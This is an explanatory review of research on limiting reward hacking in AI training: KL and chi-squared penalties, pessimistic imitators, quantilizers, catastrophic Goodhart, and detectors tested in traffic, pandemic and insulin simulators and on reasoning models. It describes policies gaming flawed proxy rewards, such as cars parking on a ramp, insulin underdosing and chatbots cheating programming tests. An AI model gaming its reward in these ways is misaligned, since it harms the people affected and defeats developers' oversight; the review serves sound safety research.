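If model A is correct, the clerk never deletes a file. The ordinary imitator still gives deletion a 5% chance, so an agent could delete every file with a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats. Any policy that ever deletes a file has infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator. The pessimistic probabilities add up to only 90%, and the imitator asks a person what to do the other 10% of the time.

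As long as the correct model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a budget that limits divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. This removes the problem with the triangle inequality. If the imitator discards models slowly enough, it keeps the correct one with high probability, but slower discarding also leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

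Those requests become rarer over time. The 2022 paper proved that the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking is finite. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this. The imitator would then ask 10% of the time at step 100 and 0.1% of the time at step one million, and it would have made about 2,000 requests by then. In the worst case, the plausible models disagree so completely that every action gets zero probability and the agent can't act without help.

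The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to even approximate this imitator for a modern language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Several separately trained models might stand in for the list of plausible ones. The researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that any limit that rules out radically inhuman behaviour may rule out some superhuman achievements.

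*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to the agent's expectations about reward instead. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent expects that an unfamiliar scheme could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a great deal. A trusted mentor, which may be a person or another policy, takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or lower. With L = 999, an agent that otherwise expects to earn 1 at every step would hand over control once it assigned a 0.2% chance to earning −999 forever.

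Ebtekar and Cohen prove that only a mentor, never the part of the agent that maximises reward, can be the first to cause an event with a sufficiently short description. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The agent needs no KL limit, but it needs a lot of the mentors' time, because they also take over at random moments to show it new strategies. Under the schedule in the theorem, if the agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's, mentors would still act about a fifth of the time after a million steps. The agent is also theoretical, and nobody can run it exactly.

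Some practical evidence supports putting the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model, which may overrate unfamiliar answers, with a pessimistic one. The KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained on the ordinary model, but the policy trained on the pessimistic model did better without it.

### When extreme errors make KL cheap

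Cohen and colleagues' theorem depends on the reference being an imperfect imitation, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a failure that can happen even with a perfectly trustworthy reference. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error in its score. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Stock-market returns are a familiar example. Extreme values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution.

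Suppose the chance that an answer from the starting model has an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A second policy behaves like the starting model, except that a share 1/√t of its answers have errors above t. Errors above t average 1.5t in this distribution, which gives the following results.

| Error level t | Share of starting model's answers above t | Share of new policy's answers above t | Gain in average proxy reward | KL from starting model |
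|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.22 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 nats |
| 100 million | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 nats |

The proxy reward grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the new answers are of ordinary quality, the true value hardly changes, because they are so rare and score highly only by mistake. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. If the chance of an error above t were instead e^−t, which is light-tailed, the policy in the first row would have a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

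Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit, if there is no limit to how good an answer can be. For example, if value and error follow the same normal distribution, an answer that scores four points above average has a true value that is, on average, two points above average.

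Independence is a strong assumption. The paper gives an example in which the score has large random errors for answers of ordinary quality and no errors for very good or very bad ones. The score is right on average at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to ordinary answers with large positive errors. Selecting for higher and higher scores therefore brings the true value of the selected answers back down to average.

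To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's result on the random strings was ambiguous.

Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts. It was so unlikely under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart would require a far higher score for far less KL. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger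 search might find worse ones.

They also doubt that ordinary training would lead to the policies in their theorem, which are only one family among many with high proxy rewards. With a standard penalty, they think KL and reward would more likely both grow, and true value might grow too. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap KL at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is very high, a policy under such a cap may gain more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

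A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can fail to distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. If a trading system's reward stops falling once losses pass some level, the system is penalized equally for losing a lot of money and losing all of it.

These results do not fully explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall. If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, true reward would not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors and true value are linked, with the features that earn undeserved points also making answers worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

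### Penalising large ratios

In the table above, KL stays small because it multiplies the logarithm of a huge probability ratio by a tiny probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and at infinite order the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. At order 2, which is closely related to chi-squared divergence, the policy in the first row of the table would be about 18 nats from the starting model and the one in the last row about 37. This measure rises as the policy becomes more extreme, while KL falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits how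 far the average reward can rise.

They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Like Kwa and colleagues, they note that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. This preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates the extremes. They used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a proxy for true reward. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores usually rose and levelled off.

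In another experiment, heavy tails came from the policy exploiting the reward model itself. The researchers passed the policy's raw token IDs straight to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so text that was nonsense to a reader could earn a very high score. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's ratings eventually fell. Under the Rényi penalties, the tail was lighter and the separate ratings levelled off. This suggests that a reward model whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary text may produce heavy-tailed scores once a policy starts exploiting its errors.

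Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, and Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient throughout, so the higher orders penalised any policy at least as much as KL did.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed a design, called a quantilizer, that caps the ratio directly. She presented it at a workshop in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

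No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If c(a) is the harm an action does, P(a) is its probability under the quantilizer and p(a) is its base probability, then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × the base distribution's expected harm.

This holds for any harm that is never negative, so designers don't have to know in advance what the harm is. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility.

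Suppose a person's ordinary way of doing a job causes a $100 million disaster once in a million times, for an expected cost of $100 per job. A 0.1-quantilizer causes the disaster at most once in 100,000 times, so its expected cost is at most $1,000 per job. Its KL divergence from the person is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats could cause the disaster about 20% of the time, for an expected cost of about $20 million per job.

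GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-n sampling gives the same kind of guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as in a single sample. So best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer have the same upper bound on expected harm.

Limiting the harm does not guarantee a benefit. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to that of the base distribution. A quantilizer with a very small q would then be no more useful than the person it started from.

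The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. If an imitation takes a forbidden action 1% of the time and the utility function ranks that action highest, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it every time, even though the real person never would. If ordinary actions carry large risks that equally large benefits usually offset, multiplying the expected harm by ten may be unacceptable. MIRI lists this as a weakness, along with poor behaviour in repeated games. A system that separately picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make some sequences of actions 10 billion times as likely. For a language model, the cap would have to apply to whole answers or conversations, because the ratios for individual tokens also multiply.

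Someone must also choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that stricter selection may seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI had partly answered this by arguing that a quantilizer will rarely build an unrestricted maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. If a person would build one in a million cases, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one in 10,000, but this cap would not apply to anything the maximiser did afterwards.

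## Reward hacking in traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators

Researchers can define the true reward exactly in a simulator, but not for a chatbot. This lets them train a policy on a flawed reward, measure how badly it does on the true reward, and check whether its divergence from a trusted policy would have revealed the problem.

### Larger policies and stranger behaviour

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars that share the road with simulated human drivers. In the pandemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules each day. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the insulin simulator, the policy sets the insulin dose for a patient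 with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. In the fourth simulator, the Atari game Riverraid, the policy flies a plane.

The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulators, with three kinds of error. Some give the right goals the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others use a different quantity to represent the same goal, such as average speed in place of commute time. One measures speed only near a junction instead of along the whole road. For each proxy, they trained policies whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

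In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Small policies merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies stop the self-driving car on the ramp indefinitely. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars all drive at 20 metres per second when the ramp cars merge. If two cars stay stopped on the ramp instead, the other 18 can drive at 25 metres per second, and the average rises to 22.5 even though the two stopped cars never finish their commutes.

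True reward fell as policies grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly as a new kind of behaviour appeared, a shift that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Someone who had watched only the smaller policies would have had little warning of these shifts.

New behaviour did not always mean a worse policy. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the number of points scored. Larger policies shot less than smaller ones, survived longer and scored more points. In the pandemic simulator, larger policies tightened the rules earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure because their true reward includes a political penalty for imposing rules before the public can see a reason for them. With a smaller penalty,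 the same behaviour might have counted as an improvement.

### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly from their traffic and pandemic policies to test whether a trusted policy could help catch such failures. A detector receives several unknown policies and one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal. It must identify which unknown policies are "problematic" without seeing the true reward. The trusted policies are fairly small, because small policies had done reasonably well without hacking. The one for the average-speed task has a single hidden layer of four units.

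The researchers' own detectors work as follows.

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for traffic and 32 times for the pandemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic, record the situation and the probability the unknown policy gives to each action.
3. Compute the probabilities the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
4. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
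5. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The comparison uses the situations that the unknown policy reaches, since those are where it would do any harm. But the trusted policy may never have encountered some of them, such as a queue behind a car parked on a ramp, so its choices there may be a poor guide to sensible behaviour.

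For the distance, the researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which they define as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

(Many textbooks take the square root of this.) It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For the earlier pair of models that answer yes or no with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), it is about 0.11. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.10 nats, and the two measures often behave alike.

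The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, where 50% is guessing.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Flawed policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
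| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did best on the bottleneck task, where a highway narrows from four lanes to one. It was no better than guessing on the pandemic task and barely better on the average-speed task, where the cars parked on the ramp.

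The mean distance from the trusted policy helps detect policies that always differ from it slightly, while the range helps detect policies that usually match it but occasionally differ greatly. For example, a pandemic policy at a distance of 0.1 from the trusted policy on each of 200 days would have a mean of 0.1 and a range of zero. A policy that agreed perfectly on 195 days and was at a distance of 0.9 on the other five would have a mean of only about 0.02 but a range of 0.9.

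This may explain the pandemic results. A policy that tightens the rules early could differ sharply from the trusted policy on a few decisive days and match it on most others. Pan and colleagues do not test this explanation. They reasonably take the mixed results as a sign that better detectors are possible, but a developer with a new task would need some labelled examples of flawed policies to know whether to use the mean or the range.

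### How little data the scores rest on

Polynomaly contains 74 policies, so each score depends on few comparisons. The bottleneck task has nine flawed policies and three sound ones, which makes 27 pairs, and an AUROC of 88.9% means that the detector ranked 24 of them correctly. Each sound policy appears in nine pairs, so one unusual sound policy could move the score by up to 33 percentage points. On the pandemic task, the detector ranked 19 of 42 pairs correctly (45.2%), and guessing would get 21 right on average. This result is too close to chance to show that sound policies diverged more than flawed ones.

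The paper also reports F-1 scores, some of which look better than they are. F-1 combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are flawed) with recall (the share of flawed policies that get flagged):

F-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers tried every cut-off for each detector and reported the best F-1. One possible cut-off flags every policy, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of policies that are flawed. On the task where 7 out of 10 policies are flawed, its F-1 is 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or 0.824, and all three detectors scored exactly that. The detector based on the range of Hellinger distances scored 0.720 on the task with speed measured near the junction and 0.857 on the bottleneck, the same as flagging every policy. So five of the 15 F-1 scores in the table of results could have come from flagging every policy.

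The range did much better in the pandemic simulator, with an F-1 of 0.923 against 0.632 for flagging every policy. Six of the 13 policies were flawed, so this score means the range caught all six and raised one false alarm. This is the strongest result in the benchmark, although the researchers picked the cut-off using the same 13 policies.

The labels add further uncertainty. One author labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies. The researchers left out the ambiguous ones, which makes detection easier. About half of the remaining policies are problematic, and a larger share of the alarms would be false if problematic policies were rarer.

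### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

Pan and colleagues suggested using a detector during training to steer policies away from bad behaviour, but warned that a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a divergence penalty with a guarantee. They first defined reward hacking, which is harder than it seems. A score that is the opposite of the true reward would produce terrible policies, but nobody would choose it as a proxy. Earlier researchers had defined an "unhackable" proxy so strictly that only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualified.

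Their definition uses a trusted base policy that shows how people or existing systems normally behave. A score is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

For traffic, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy. The correlation breaks down when cars stop on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the same two rewards in runs of their own trained policies, so whether speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time depends on which policy is driving.

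Under this definition, a policy that outperforms the base policy is not reward hacking, even if it falls far short of what its designers hoped for. This standard is easy to meet when the base policy is poor.

### Nearly the same doses, very different blood sugar

The KL penalty in RLHF compares two policies' action probabilities in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues use the insulin simulator to show how this can miss a disaster. In their version the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. (In the earlier study health was the proxy and cost the true reward, so larger policies "failed" by giving more insulin than was economical.)

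A policy trained to reduce the cost of insulin learns to give slightly less of it. At any one step its dose is almost the same as the base policy's, so the action divergence is small, but the effects of the shortfalls add up. If each one raised blood glucose by a hypothetical 0.5 mg/dL, the 288 doses in a day would raise it by 144 mg/dL. The researchers plot two policies that typically give nearly the same doses, yet one of them takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

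Their solution is to compare where the policies end up. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state, or each pair of state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

The discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. In the insulin example, the two policies have similar action probabilities but very different occupancy measures, because the patient has high glucose for most of the day under one policy but not the other.

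Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. For a very broad family of penalties on action divergence, including KL and chi-squared, they construct a case where a policy scores better than the base policy even after the penalty but earns less true reward. In rough outline, the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that leaves the patient with high glucose until the end of the run, and runs last 100 steps on average. The patient spends about half the time with high glucose. A second policy makes the mistake 2% of the time, and the patient then spends about two thirds of the time with high glucose. The KL divergence between the policies is only 0.004 nats at each step where the mistake is possible. If both policies were 100 times less likely to make the mistake and runs were 100 times longer, the patient would fare about as badly, but the divergence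 per step would be 100 times smaller.

Cohen and colleagues advise adding up the divergence over a whole answer, which would help here because the total stays at about 0.13 nats however small the individual chances are. The proof covers penalties on the average divergence per step.

For an ordinary chatbot, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the model's token probabilities already determine how likely it is to produce each text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of KL divergence are therefore equal once the per-token divergences are added up. They expect the two to differ when developers train agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the same action can lead to different situations.

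### Chi-squared divergence and the guarantee

The researchers also replace KL with chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) [P(x)/Q(x) − 1]

Chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio minus one. It is about 1 for the earlier model that deletes a hospital's records and about 7.1 for the harmless change of tone. The change of tone still has the larger divergence, but by a factor of 7 instead of the factor of 300 under KL. For the first policy in the earlier table on heavy-tailed reward errors, chi-squared is about 100 million, compared with 0.22 nats of KL.

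The main theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

(gain in true reward) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy. σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, so the formula measures each gain against the normal variation in that reward. r is the correlation between the two rewards, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the new policy's occupancy measure to the base policy's. The square root is the amount of the proxy gain that might be worthless. It grows as the policy moves away from the base policy and shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

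The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a leftover with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving away from the base policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The leftover can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must be r times the gain in true reward.

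Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, and χ² is 4. Up to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of that rise could be spurious. That leaves 0.3, so true reward must have risen by at least 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the policy had moved further for the same proxy gain, so that χ² were 9, the spurious part could be as large as 1.8, more than the whole rise, and a gain in true reward would no longer be guaranteed. True reward might still have risen, but under the theorem it could also have fallen by up to 0.375 standard deviations.

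Laidlaw and colleagues prove that choosing a poor proxy doesn't increase the guaranteed gain, despite the division by r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². The guaranteed gain is at most half of √χ² when r is 0.8, and about a tenth of it when r is 0.2.

The theorem applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. It also does not guarantee improvement. The researchers construct cases in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side of the formula cannot rise above zero. A designer who maximises the right-hand side can at least avoid reward hacking, since staying with the base policy gives a value of zero.

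### What the penalties achieved

Nobody can calculate these occupancy measures exactly in a large simulator, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. If the classifier is accurate, its output shows how many times more often the new policy produces a given state and action than the base policy does. The algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the proxy reward, then updates the policy and retrains the classifier.

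The researchers compared penalties on action probabilities with penalties on occupancy, using both KL and chi-squared. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for each penalty, at the strength that worked best. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
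| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy. In the insulin simulator, penalties on actions prevented this but gave no improvement, and the KL penalty on actions failed to beat the base policy at any of 14 strengths. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Nearly all of this came from measuring occupancy instead of actions, since KL on occupancy did almost as well. Using chi-squared instead of KL mattered more in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and can earn proxy reward by standing in a spot that makes every plant look watered. There,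 chi-squared on occupancy scored 9.17, KL on occupancy 6.86 and the base policy 5.86.

The results were weaker in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy reward leaves out political cost. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed only about 11% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. A penalty can stop a policy from exploiting an omission in the proxy, but it can't provide the information that was left out.

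The researchers also trained chatbots with 1.4 billion parameters, using a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the starting model. The chi-squared penalty was also more dependable. All five chatbots trained with it beat the starting model's answers between 52% and 54% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, while one of the five trained with the KL penalty won only 12% of the time.

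An important weakness of these comparisons is that picking the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward. In the insulin simulator, a coefficient of 0.025 for the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy gave a true reward of −50.9 thousand. Doubling the coefficient gave −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy's reward.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

The penalty depends on the correlation r, which designers rarely know, and many different true rewards could have the same correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For any policy they can calculate this worst reward directly. If g is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, training maximises

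r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The new objective differs from the earlier penalty mainly by subtracting g² from the chi-squared divergence. Any policy that raises the proxy by g has a divergence of at least g², so the new objective penalises only the divergence beyond that minimum. It also gives a slightly stronger guarantee, raising the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to about 0.41 standard deviations in the example with r = 0.8, g = 1.5 and χ² = 4.

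The other change, a practical one, is to train the classifier for longer. Liu and colleagues found that the original algorithm undertrained it, so the algorithm's traffic policy spent about 0.04% of its time in situations and actions that the base policy never produced, where the true reward could be anything. They made this change both in their own method and in a second version of the original one.

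| Policy | Traffic: true reward | Traffic: worst case | Pandemic: true reward | Pandemic: worst case | Glucose: true reward (thousands) | Glucose: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | – | −12.01 | – | −79.7 | – |
| Original occupancy penalty | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −5.3 million | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| Same penalty, better-trained classifier | −799 | −13,500 | −11.06 | −4.5 million | −48.3 | −8.8 |
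| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −63 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

The worst-case figures are in standard deviations and exclude runs that reached situations the base policy never covered. Worst-case training does far better on this measure, as expected, because it optimises for it. On the true reward, it did somewhat worse than the original penalty in traffic and slightly better in the other two simulators. It protects against the possibility that the true reward is less favourable to the policy than the one the researchers wrote down.

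A fairer test gave some support for training against the worst case. For traffic and the pandemic, the researchers sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. The worst-case policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The original method's pandemic policy did better in its inventors' own experiments, where it beat the base policy.

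Liu and colleagues also offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. Designers can then read the weights of the worst reward. For the traffic policy, nearly all the weight fell on the gap between cars, so a designer could check that part of the reward first. This version was less robust when the true reward contained a feature missing from the list. In the pandemic simulator, its worst-case score under such rewards fell from 0.65 to −0.17 when the researchers added political cost.

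Designers still have to choose r, and a bad choice can cause the failure the method is meant to prevent. In traffic, seven of the nine values the researchers tried produced policies with a lower true reward than the base policy. They chose the value with the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without the true reward, and the resulting policy beat the base policy in all four simulators.

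If designers can obtain the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, they can estimate the correlation r directly. With 100 independent samples and a measured r of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. The classifier is harder to check. In the pandemic and insulin simulators it detected no behaviour that was new to the base policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare events.

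## Reasoning models that diverge because they improve

In the traffic and insulin simulators, policies that moved far from a trusted policy often did serious damage. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, also move away from their starting models during training, but much of this movement makes them better at solving problems. Some developers have therefore stopped penalising it.

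### Training against an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, so developers don't need a reward model. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an open recipe for training a model this way on mathematics. An answer receives a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the known answer and −1 otherwise. To make the check reliable, the researchers chose or rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, they rewrote a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c so that the new answer was a + b + c.

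DAPO is a modified version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used in training the specialist models that it merged into DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes tokens more likely if they are in answers with a positive advantage and less likely if they are in answers with a negative one. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so DAPO skips it.

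GRPO normally restrains the model in two ways. Clipping compares the model with its own version from just before the current round of updates, and stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by about 20%. The KL penalty compares the model with its fixed starting point, as in RLHF. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 28%, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise faster, and drops the KL penalty. Clipping alone doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting point, because each round uses a new comparison point. A token with a probability of 1% that gained 28% in each of 18 rounds would end up at about 85%.

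The researchers dropped the penalty because they consider it unnecessary for a model that learns to reason at length. Such a model can diverge a great deal from where it started, whereas RLHF is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far. They also point out that reward models tend to suffer from reward hacking, which the automatic check is meant to avoid. That argument is reasonable for mathematics problems with whole-number answers, but some automatic checks are much easier to cheat, and chatbots learned to cheat the tests in the programming tasks that Beigi and colleagues studied.

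The finished model solved 50% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. A comparable DeepSeek model had solved 47% after twice as many training steps. The paper's breakdown of the gains doesn't include removing the penalty, so the result shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

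### What recipes of 2026 do with the penalty

Training recipes published in 2026 differ on whether to use the usual KL penalty. *DeepTool* includes it in the training formula but sets its coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2*, a recipe for science and mathematics problems, drops both the penalty and the reference model because two models would not fit in the memory of the two available processors. *KARL*, which trains models to hallucinate less, keeps the penalty.

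There is also evidence that removing a KL penalty can ruin training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found in controlled tests that GRPO without a penalty made more errors as training went on when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. But that penalty measured distance from the recent snapshot that had generated the training answers, because the models were trained from scratch and had no separate reference. The penalty kept training stable without relying on trust in an earlier model.

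The penalty can also preserve variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and otherwise fails. Under the KL-regularised objective, the best policy still uses A three times as often as B, because both methods earn the same reward and their probabilities grow by the same factor. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that without the penalty the model collapses to whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start, so here it would use only A.

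### Most tokens barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, found that removing the penalty does not make a model change everywhere at once. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B, an older open base model, with two versions that had learned to reason through RLVR, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every AIME problem, and the team calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its next-token probabilities and the base model's at every position.

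The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The average was highest near the beginning of an answer, where a model chooses its approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats the result and stops.

Even where the two models diverged clearly, the trained model rarely favoured a token that was very unlikely under the base model. The team looked at positions with a divergence above 0.1 nats, about that between the earlier pair of models that answer yes 50% and 90% of the time. At those positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The base model had given that token a probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases under DAPO and almost none under SimpleRL.

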